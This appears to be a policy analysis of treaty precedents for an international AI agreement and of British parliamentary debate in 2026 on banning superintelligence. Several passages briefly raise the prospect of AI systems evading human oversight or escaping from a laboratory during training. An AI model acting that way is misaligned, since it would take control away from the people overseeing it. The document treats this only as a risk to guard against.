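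Even with better technology, governments will have to decide how much certainty about compliance is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each number reflected how much doubt and how much spying a government would accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

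Daley expects the same dispute to arise over AI, with each side's response making it worse. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see. Its rival will then be less certain of its compliance and demand more access, which will increase the fear of spying. Opponents of a treaty can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. He suggests that both countries test the proposed methods together before their positions harden, and measure what secrets each method exposes as well as what violations it detects.

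Rivals have sometimes accepted very intrusive checks. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, scored arms control treaties on the strength of their verification. START I, which cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, came first with 59, followed by its successor New START with 57 and the 1987 missile treaty with 54. The analysis attributes these scores less to the danger of the weapons than to political symmetry, since both sides had the same reasons and ability to demand strict checks. The United States and China are closer to this symmetry than a large group of countries would be, but a government that thinks it is winning the AI race has less reason to open its data centres to inspectors.

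Inspectors also need to detect a forbidden run quickly, because they can't undo it once the developer has finished and copied the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that the parties have agreed in advance. In the example, inspectors would have less than 100 days to notice the site, get inside and persuade their governments to act.

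## Do agreements work when a major power stays out?

Inspectors can catch a member that cheats, but they have no right to visit a country that never joined. Governments have faced this problem before, with nuclear and biological weapons, landmines, and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. The treaties on these had very different rules about who had to join before the limits took effect.

| Treaty | Needed before it took effect | Major powers outside |
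|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | US, UK, Soviet Union and 40 other states | France and China until 1992; India and Israel still |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | US, UK, Soviet Union and 19 other states | France and China until 1984; Israel still |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | US and Soviet Union | All others, including China |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 parties with two-thirds of world consumption | China until 1991; India until 1992 |
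| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | Israel |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | US, Russia, China, India and Israel (not in force) |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Any 40 states | US, Russia, China, India and Israel |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Any 30 states | US, Russia, China, India and Israel |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any 50 states | All nine nuclear-armed states |

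These cases do not isolate the effect of participation rules, because governments choose the rule to suit the problem. They tend to insist on full membership where they most fear their rivals, and a treaty made in those conditions might have struggled under any rule.

### A test ban that waits for 44 states

The 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) before it can take effect all had nuclear reactors when diplomats wrote it. This requirement was meant to protect each state from being bound alone. By October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), but it still lacked ratification by nine of the 44. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing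 America's failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Testing almost stopped anyway. States had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, before the treaty opened for signature. Since then, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and none of them had signed it. The treaty was not the only reason testing declined. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped by 1992, and after decades of testing they could maintain their weapons with computer models and laboratory work. Giving up tests was harder for countries still developing a bomb.

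The missing ratifications matter most when states disagree about whether a test took place. The test ban treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but short-notice inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very low-yield test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association calls the seismic data inconclusive, and nobody has the right to inspect the site. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Russia and China deny his accusations, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

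States can hold back for decades while they wait for a treaty, but their restraint is fragile if one suspects another of cheating. A voluntary AI pause would have the same weakness, and developers would still have a great deal to gain from continuing when it began.

### Two treaties that began without everyone

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without France and China, which both already had nuclear weapons. France said it would behave as if it were a member. China denounced the treaty and, according to declassified American assessments, later helped Pakistan's bomb programme. Both countries eventually joined in 1992, but in the 22 years before that, a country outside the treaty could do real damage.

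The unequal duties in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made an early start easier. The recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, while the other members accepted inspections in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan probably mattered as much as the treaty did, because they reduced those countries' need for their own bombs. A similar AI agreement might slow the spread of dangerous models, but it would leave the leading developers free to keep building them.

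The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could not take effect without most of the big consumers of those chemicals, but no single country could block it. It needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of their worldwide consumption in 1986. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together consumed 82% of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), according to Gilligan (2004).

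Within a year, members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and they later stopped exporting to those countries. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay for their new equipment. China and India joined soon afterwards. It also helped that few companies made CFCs and that the largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes.

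The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions changed each country's incentives, because a country lost more by staying out as more countries joined. In an invented example, ten equal countries each lose 4 by accepting a limit. Members don't trade with outsiders, and a country loses 1 for every partner it can no longer trade with.

- If six of the other nine belong, a country that joins loses 4 from the limit and 3 from lost trade, or 7 in all. Staying out costs it 6, so it stays out.
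- If seven of the other nine belong, joining costs 6 and staying out costs 7, so it joins.

A clause that keeps the treaty from taking effect until eight countries have ratified it protects the first countries to sign. None of them has to comply with the limit or lose any trade until the treaty has enough members to last.

The same calculation shows how an absent major power can break up an agreement. Suppose eight ordinary countries have joined, but the two outside are so large that a member loses 4 by giving up trade with either. Each member now loses 12 by staying in and would lose only 7 by leaving, so the group falls apart even though four-fifths of the countries belong. A middle-power coalition that tries to cut off trade with both the United States and China faces this problem. It could do better by withholding only a few goods that the two cannot easily replace, such as chipmaking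 machines, and continuing the rest of its trade.

### Bans without the main military powers

Canada began the effort to ban mines because the CCW, whose consensus rule now holds up the talks on autonomous weapons, had produced only modest limits on them. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In December 1997, 122 countries signed it.

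The Mine Ban Treaty has had large effects among its members. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) records that 94 of them have destroyed more than 55 million mines in total, which can no longer be laid or sold, whatever non-members such as Russia and China do. According to Global Rift, 32 members have also cleared all their known minefields.

The evidence that the mine ban treaty influenced states outside it is weaker. Global Rift overstates the major holdouts' restraint when it says they largely avoided using mines for years. Russia used them in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan laid huge numbers along their border in 2001 and 2002. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, but sent some to Ukraine in late 2024. Landmine Monitor still lists 12 states outside the treaty that make mines or have not ruled out making them, including China, India and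 Russia.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Just over half were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The count includes homemade mines and unexploded bombs, so it is an imperfect measure of the treaty's success.

The treaty has had the most trouble among members that border a major power that has not joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left because of the threat from Russia. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, in February 2026. Ukraine cannot do the same, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. It has instead announced that it is "suspending" the treaty, though the treaty does not allow suspension. Even so, Lebanon has joined, and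 162 countries remain bound.

According to the mine-clearance charity MAG (2026), the mine ban inspired the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which don't explode until a civilian finds them. Members had destroyed all their declared stocks by the end of 2023. The ban also had some effect outside its membership. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop production, citing falling orders and the political climate. But Russia and Ukraine have used these weapons since 2022, the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025.

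The nuclear weapons ban (TPNW) has achieved the least, and so far no nuclear-armed state has disarmed because of it. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 of Asia's 45 states as members, signatories or other supporters, but all five of the region's nuclear-armed states oppose it. Supporters hope to stigmatize nuclear weapons, as campaigners did with mines. But many members of the mine ban had mines to destroy, while no member of the nuclear ban had nuclear weapons when it joined.

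A ban on autonomous weapons without the major powers would be closer to the mine ban, because Ukraine, Turkey or South Korea would have weapons to give up. Poland's example suggests that such a promise might not last long if Russian drones were massing across the border.

### Treaties that the main powers did join

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, but the Soviet Union used its membership as cover for a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the leak only in 1992.

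The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments later spent years negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheating. Having all the leading powers as members gave no protection when nobody could check what they did. The convention still had some value, since it gave other governments a clear rule to point to and no state now openly claims a right to biological weapons.

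The INF Treaty is the best precedent for beginning with two powers. It had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and strict inspections. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and Russia ended in August 2019. The main American complaint was that Russia had built a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, had built up a large missile force while the treaty stopped the United States from matching it. China's absence hardly mattered when the treaty was signed in 1987, because its force was small. But in 2017 Harry Harris, the head of US Pacific Command, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would have broken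 the treaty if China had belonged. By October 2026, with no arms control treaty left between the United States and Russia, the Trump administration was pressing China for visits to each other's nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

A two-power AI agreement could face the same problem much sooner. China's missiles became a reason to leave the INF Treaty only after thirty years, but MIRI expects other developers to catch up with the United States and China within a couple of years of a pause.

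### Does wide membership weaken an agreement?

Political scientists use "depth" to mean how much a treaty changes its members' behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) warned in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* against judging treaties by how well states obey them. Countries often comply because the rules they wrote require little more than they would have done anyway. Every member of the nuclear ban treaty, for example, complies with its central rule, but no arsenal has shrunk as a result. Likewise, compliance with a vague pledge of human involvement in military AI would be weak evidence that the pledge had changed anything.

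Adding members to a treaty can reduce how much it requires. Suppose five countries of equal size would accept cuts in some harmful activity of 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If all five join and every member must make the same cut, the treaty can require only the 10% that the least willing member would accept.

| Members | Each member's cut | Cut in the five countries' total |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 10% | 10% |
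| The four most willing | 20% | 16% |
| The three most willing | 30% | 18% |
| The two most willing | 40% | 16% |
| All five, each with its own limit | 10% to 50% | 30% |

In this example, three countries achieve more than five. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states can reduce this trade-off by starting with the most willing countries and admitting others later. The fourth country in the example could join only once it would accept a 30% cut, so its arrival would not weaken the rule. They tested the idea on the history of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements. This approach works best when outsiders want to join. Countries in eastern Europe changed their laws to gain access to the EU's market, but the United States has no such reason to adopt a middle-power rule on AI.

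Gilligan replied that the trade-off arises only when all members have to adopt the same policy. If each can accept a different limit, a reluctant country can join without weakening anyone else's commitment, as in the last row of the table. The Montreal Protocol did this by giving poorer countries more time, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty used a much less popular version of the same method. Rivals find it harder to agree on different limits. China is unlikely to accept a lower ceiling on training than the United States, and the United States would not accept an equal one if it expected to lose its lead.

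Adding members can also cause problems later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines whether the world trade system, which decides by consensus, became less able to deepen cooperation as it grew. When decisions require consensus, as they also do in the talks on autonomous weapons, each new member could block them.

Barrett reached a more pessimistic result in a 1994 model of environmental treaties that no outside authority could enforce. Many countries would join such a treaty only when it gained them little more than acting separately. When cooperation offered large gains, each country was too tempted to leave the work to others. His later account of the Montreal Protocol suggests that trade restrictions and payments can overcome this temptation by changing what each country gains by joining.

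In all of this research, partial success counts as success. If three countries cut pollution, the air is cleaner even if two others do nothing. The table would therefore mislead a government worried about superintelligence, which a fourth developer could still build after three others had agreed not to.

### Precedents cited in the House of Lords

Politicians who want an AI treaty often cite these cases, sometimes inaccurately. In a January 2026 debate on superintelligence, Lord Clement-Jones said of the Montreal Protocol that "every country signed it within two years" (Hansard, 2026). The protocol had only 46 signatories, and membership became universal in 2009, after 22 years. His wider point, that governments can act quickly during a period of rivalry, is sound. The protocol took effect less than 16 months after the first signatures, and the Soviet Union was among its early members. But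 its history supports starting with a limited group and giving other countries reasons to join, rather than expecting everyone to sign at once.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath cited a "landmark nuclear de-escalation treaty" of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and said that over 98% of the world's nations had ratified "those agreements". The figure is right for the convention, which has 193 members. The nuclear treaty was presumably the INF Treaty, which only two countries signed and which is no longer in force.

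The Chemical Weapons Convention is a stronger precedent than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In 2023, the chemical convention's inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stocks. But members can keep stocks they don't declare. International investigators found that Syrian forces used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013.

Baroness Foster reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had pointed to the Geneva agreement on chemical weapons as a template. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of these weapons in war. Many states ratified it while reserving the right to use gas against a country that was not a party or that used it first, so they could accept the ban without waiting for every rival to join. The United States did not ratify until 1975, yet the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War largely avoided using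 gas in battle, mostly because each side feared retaliation. That fear gave less protection to countries that could not retaliate. Italy used gas against Ethiopians in the 1930s although it had ratified the protocol, and Japan used gas in China.

Lord Hunt also praised Britain's Warnock committee, which proposed in 1984 that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Britain made the limit law, and other countries copied it without a treaty. The limit was easy to accept because nobody at the time could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for nearly that long. After researchers came close to 14 days in 2016, some began asking for a longer limit, and in 2021 the main international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket objection to going further. An early ban on superintelligence might also be easier to agree on than a late one, but developers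 are already spending heavily to build superintelligence.

Lord Markham argued that regulation "works only if everyone in the world follows", and cited North Korea's bomb as a warning. North Korea does show that a determined state can build a bomb despite a treaty. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty remained useful after failing there, and the mine ban has saved people in countries whose neighbours never joined. His claim is much stronger for superintelligence than for these weapons.

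### Which features carry over to AI

AI chips come from even fewer suppliers than CFCs did, so restricting sales to countries outside an agreement could work if the supplying countries joined. The United States, then home to the largest CFC manufacturer, was a leading supporter of CFC limits in 1987. It is now home to the leading chip designer but opposes binding limits on AI, which leaves other governments with less leverage. Finished open-weight models are more like landmines, which armed groups can obtain or make without buying from a treaty member.

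Some activities are also easier for outsiders to detect than others. Seismic stations in other countries can record a nuclear explosion without the tester's permission, which helped the test ban to work before it was law. Outsiders can spot the largest AI training sites, but they can't see what those sites compute. Forbidden work on software for autonomous weapons is harder to detect because, as in the Soviet biological weapons programme, the same laboratory can do permitted and forbidden work.

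AI may differ most from the successful cases in its military value. Armies could manage without CFCs, which were used in refrigerators. European governments that gave up mines when they felt safe took them back when they no longer did. AI's value to armies is still rising. Rules will probably last longest where a power gives up little by accepting them, such as rules against letting AI make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons or against helping private groups make pathogens. Neither rule requires the United States or China to surrender an advantage over the other.

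AI's rapid development makes it risky to count on absent powers joining later. France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty 22 years after it came into force. Landmines changed little between 1998 and 2020, but a compute limit can be out of date within a year. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for updating limits offers a partial solution. Its parties review the science at least every four years and can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority includes enough rich and poor countries. The new limits then bind every party without another ratification. This is slower than letting an Executive Council make changes, as MIRI's draft would, but it gives members outside the council a vote. An AI treaty could use the same procedure with reviews every few months.

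## How the British Parliament and government have argued it

Britain would be a minor party to any treaty on superintelligence. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the government's AI Security Institute is one of the few public bodies that can test frontier models well. Britain will also hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, Russia and India. Throughout 2026, British politicians argued about how far Britain should go while stronger countries keep developing the technology.

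Much of the argument took place in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, whose members are called peers. In most of the exchanges, peers questioned a minister and did not vote.

### The exchanges of 8 and 26 January

On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI under control. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had recently warned that autonomous systems might evade human oversight. Fairfax wanted ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it, according to the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament (2026). He did not make the British ban conditional on the agreement.

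Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservative opposition, thought national approaches would not be enough. The chips, data, money, energy and skills behind any large AI system come from many countries, so one country's rules cover only part of it. He wanted Britain to lead the search for global standards. He also conceded that some countries and organisations have stronger incentives to move fast than to move safely, which is the main reason such standards are hard to achieve.

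Baroness Kidron, who belongs to no party, was more worried about dependence on American companies. She argued that if Britain's army, police and hospitals cannot switch suppliers, the country loses the power to refuse those suppliers' systems. Lord Leong, for the government, agreed that American companies supply most frontier AI, and said Britain had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to secure access. This dependence makes it riskier for Britain to press the US government for limits on AI.

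Leong also said that Britain preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use". Under this approach, a medical regulator decides what a hospital may do with a model, and a financial regulator does the same for a bank. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. For loss of control, it largely does, because an agent can escape during training or testing, before anyone uses the model in a regulated field. Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

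On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked about plans to regulate the development of superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, said that its definition and whether it could be achieved were still being debated. According to Parallel Parliament, Camrose argued that regulation of superintelligence would have to be global because AI research can happen almost anywhere. Lloyd agreed that countries had to work together, but her examples were trade relationships and joint work on testing. Clement-Jones reminded her that Labour had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. Eighteen months after the election, the government had not begun a consultation.

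### The moratorium debate of 29 January

Three days later, Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. Ten peers spoke before Lloyd replied, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

Hunt accepted that the major military powers have a strong motive to use AI to gain a decisive advantage. But they could also lose control of their weapons and infrastructure, which he argued would serve no nation, including the United States and China. As the worked example showed, such a shared fear is enough to sustain restraint only if both governments already rate the danger highly.

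He also quoted Demis Hassabis as willing to support a pause if other companies and countries did the same, and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said much the same. But Hassabis's answer in Davos concerned only companies, and a company can promise to match its competitors more easily than a government can promise to match its military rivals. His answer is therefore weaker support for a treaty than the two peers suggested.

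Foster wanted Britain to lead the diplomacy for a moratorium with "verifiable commitments from all major AI-developing nations". Such a moratorium would have to include the United States and China, but she did not think the talks had to begin with them. She suggested the Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries that includes neither, as a good place to start.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but did not think it possible in the short term. She expected the United States under President Trump to refuse to regulate AI and probably to obstruct others. She therefore thought Britain should act alone, and wanted researchers to tell the government what they were working on and companies to have their use of AI audited. Her forecast has held up fairly well for binding limits, but she did not foresee that Trump would agree to an incident channel with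 China eight months later.

Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, said a moratorium would be unenforceable. He reached this view after talking with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, but gave no reasons in his short speech. Whether he is right depends on what the moratorium covers, since inspectors would find a very large training run much more easily than research on a few hundred chips. He supported a proposal by Baroness Harding, a Conservative, for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also asked the government to consider requiring companies to allow safety tests of their models, which they now do voluntarily.

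Lord Markham, a Conservative, made the most direct case that Britain should not hold itself back without global rules. Regulation "works only if everyone in the world follows", he said, and a one-sided moratorium would leave North Korea or al-Qaeda free to reach superintelligence first. Camrose also thought that rules have to be global, but he concluded that Britain should work harder to get them.

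Markham's choice of rivals weakens his argument. Neither North Korea nor a terrorist group is likely to train a frontier model from scratch with today's methods. They are more likely to steal one or download an open-weight model. If the leading developers stopped, they would have less to copy. His argument is stronger for China, which has its own laboratories and chips, but he did not mention that country.

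He did propose that Britain act without a treaty, by spending heavily on monitoring AI and on finding a reliable "kill switch", and then offering the switch to every developer in the world. A country loses nothing by giving a rival a way to shut down the rival's own rogue systems. The rival would have to trust the design, though, because a foreign government that understands the switch could also use it as a weapon.

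The speakers did not choose from a list of positions, so the matches in the table are approximate.

| Speaker | View of a moratorium | Nearest position |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt | For; start talks with partners now | Begin with willing states |
| Baroness Foster | For, with checks on all the main developers | All major powers as the goal, willing states as the start |
| Lord Strasburger | For; "our only hope", however hard to enforce | Binding international rules, with no stated order |
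| Bishop of Hereford | For, until machines have virtues such as wisdom and can be shut down safely | An international halt, with no stated order |
| Lord Clement-Jones | For a ban until scientists broadly agree that development can be safe | Closest to the United Nations, where he had backed a call for "red lines" |
| Baroness Neville-Jones | Desirable but impossible for now | Act at home first |
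| Lord Patel | Would not work | Willing states; he named South Korea and Australia |
| Lord Tarassenko | Unenforceable | Domestic regulation |
| Lord Stevenson | Against suppressing development | Domestic regulation; little hope of an agreement |
| Lord Markham | Against a one-sided halt | Wait for all, and stay in the race meanwhile |
| Baroness Lloyd | Did not say | Stay competitive and share testing |

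Five of the ten peers wanted a moratorium or a ban, and none of the five said that Britain should wait for every major power before starting to negotiate. They disagreed about where to begin. Hunt and Foster had both received help from ControlAI, and Clement-Jones praised its campaign for a ban, so their requests were similar partly because the campaign was well organised. But several peers also quoted warnings from within the state, by MI5 and the AI Security Institute.

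In her reply, Lloyd did not say whether the government would propose a moratorium. She said that international collaboration was essential and described the institute's work, which had included testing more than 30 models and providing £15 million for research on keeping AI under control. Its findings were helping companies strengthen their safeguards. She declined to speculate about new laws.

She finished by arguing that Britain's "resilience and strategic advantage" depend on being competitive in AI, because it matters who builds the models and the infrastructure. The government was putting more than £500 million into British AI companies through a Sovereign AI Unit. Her argument resembles the American case for keeping a lead, on a smaller scale. But Britain is not ahead, and £500 million would not put it ahead, so the money is more likely to buy some independence from American suppliers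 than influence over how they build superintelligence.

### From February to July

On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when the government expected superintelligence. Leong said some experts believed that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. He added that the government would "legislate where necessary", but without stifling innovation or making Britain less competitive (Parallel Parliament (2026)). If the government takes the 2030 date seriously, it has little time to decide where legislation is necessary, because a consultation, a bill and a new regulator could easily take three years.

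In a similar Commons exchange on 20 May, an MP asked for enforceable standards agreed between countries to replace voluntary commitments. The minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. In the Lords on 4 June, another minister said it was very important that all countries apply regulation effectively (Parallel Parliament (2026)), but the government attached no proposal to that goal.

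On 23 June one peer said any agreement is "dependent on the Chinese being willing", and also on the Americans, who he said would rather lead the world than regulate. The minister addressed only his other question, about Britain's own AI industry. Another peer said the United States had recently restricted foreigners' access to certain advanced models, and asked how Britain would keep its own access. The minister again described investment at home. Some peers were now asking about access to AI as well as how to stop dangerous systems, which had been their concern at the start of the year.

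Clement-Jones had asked in February when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it had signed in 2024, but Leong gave no date. When the question came up again in June, the minister called the convention flexible and said it created no new human rights obligations, but again gave no date, according to UK Parliament. Britain can ratify the convention without American or Chinese consent, so the delay suggests that something besides the major powers' absence was also holding the government back.

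In July a minister repeated that rules should fit the sector that uses AI (UK Parliament).

### Sobel's bill and the September letter

After the incidents of summer 2026, the government's language became more urgent. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 7 September that no country could address the risks alone. Most of the measures he listed were about cyber security, and none would limit what a developer could train. They included £210 million for public services' defences and a bill requiring health, energy and transport services to manage threats better. He said the government would also consider clearer security rules for autonomous systems.

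The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in Britain. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law. Few such bills pass without government support, because ministers control most of the Commons' time.

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They came from several parties but made up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. They asked for a "coalition of the willing", so their plan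 was to start with Britain and other willing states, then seek wider agreement.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November.

Markham's objection to a one-sided halt applies less to Britain than to the United States. Britain is not close to building superintelligence, so it would give up little by banning it. For the same reason, the ban would do little to reduce the danger. It would affect Google DeepMind's work in London, but Google could move that work to California. The strongest argument for the bill is diplomatic, since Britain could hardly ask other countries to accept a ban it had rejected for itself. But an early ban could drive away researchers the country needs for testing and safety work.

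For a ban to work, developers would also need to know which training runs are illegal before anyone knows what the model can do. Lloyd's remark in January that people still disagree about the definition was an evasive answer to Hunt, but the drafting problem is real. A limit on training compute, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would be one solution.

Also on 11 September, Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the letter, asked what talks the government was holding with other governments about regulating superintelligence. In its answer on 28 September, the Foreign Office listed shared research on models and the international testing network that Britain chairs, but no negotiations on rules. It also restated the policy of regulating AI at the point of use (UK Parliament).

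The government showed a small sign of movement in between. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons committee on business and science, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Unlike the reply to Sobel, the letter did not rule anything out, though it made no commitments.

### The Commons debate and the Business Committee's report

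MPs discussed AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a secondary debating room (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025)). Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, then secured what the Cambrian News called the first main-chamber debate on regulating advanced AI. One local report, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026), announced it for the evening of 26 October. Another, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), announced it for Thursday 19 November and still described it as the first, so the October debate was probably postponed.

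Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on what he called runaway machine intelligence. Like Fairfax and Sobel, he wanted action both at home and abroad, and he wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation.

On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in which eleven MPs from three parties identified ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI. The AI Security Institute has no legal right to see a model before release, companies do not have to report incidents, and the government has no power to stop a deployment. A developer could release a model even if the institute judged it too dangerous.

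The committee also warned that most of the leading models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Chinese open-weight models could spread through the British economy because they are cheap and easy to adopt. Domestic law can still have considerable influence on companies that want to sell to British hospitals and banks, since they have a reason to accept British tests, but it offers much less protection against a system that escapes from a foreign laboratory.

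The MPs proposed combining new regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention on AI safety. Alongside the report, the committee, which had a government majority, opened a call for evidence on how Britain could help to secure a global convention in 2027, during its G20 presidency. In January the minister had not said whether she wanted an international agreement on AI.

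### Burnham's four principles

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons' other committees. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that he warned of a "dangerous tipping point". He read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. In it, the institute said that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. The institute believed, with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

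Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of this sharp increase may come from better detection and reporting. The attacks are evidence of people misusing AI rather than of AI escaping control, so they support stronger cyber defences more directly than a treaty on superintelligence.

Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript in which the prime minister set out four principles:

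1. **Control.** AI should do what people want at every level, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. **Transparency.** Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, should check whether developers are managing the risks.
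4. **AI for good.** Countries should get the most benefit from AI while reducing its risks, and developers should keep powerful models in the hands of good actors and away from bad ones.

The second principle could fill a gap in the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, which has no published requirement that companies report an escape to their own government. The third is close to the first step in Amodei's plan, which would give evaluators access similar to an employee's. It would provide for checks on companies, not governments, so the United States could not use it to find out whether China was keeping a promise.

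The fourth could cause trouble because a rule that keeps powerful models from bad actors would rule out at least some open-weight releases. Chinese developers rely heavily on these, and France and the United States have open-weight developers too. Somebody would also have to decide who the good actors are. China has long opposed exclusive groups in AI and would want to know whether this one excluded it.

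Byrne asked whether the leading companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its work. Burnham said he had spoken with leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene. But a company can welcome intervention in general and still object to publishing a particular document, so the redactions are a better guide than those conversations to how hard the second and third principles would be to apply.

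### What changed during the year

The government's description of the danger changed most. In January its minister questioned whether superintelligence was achievable, and in November the prime minister told MPs that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer. The government also became more willing to seek international rules. Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, but it appears on the later list of signatories to the Paris Call of November 2026.

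| Subject | January 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible risk for the institute to track | A reason for global action in the coming year |
| International aim | Cooperation on research and testing | Common principles, through the G20 |
| Checks on developers | Voluntary testing by the institute | Independent experts, perhaps inside companies |
| Domestic law | Regulation at the point of use; no date for a frontier AI bill | Reported plans for legislation; still no law for frontier AI |
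| Moratorium or ban | No commitment | Sobel's ban refused; no halt among the four principles |

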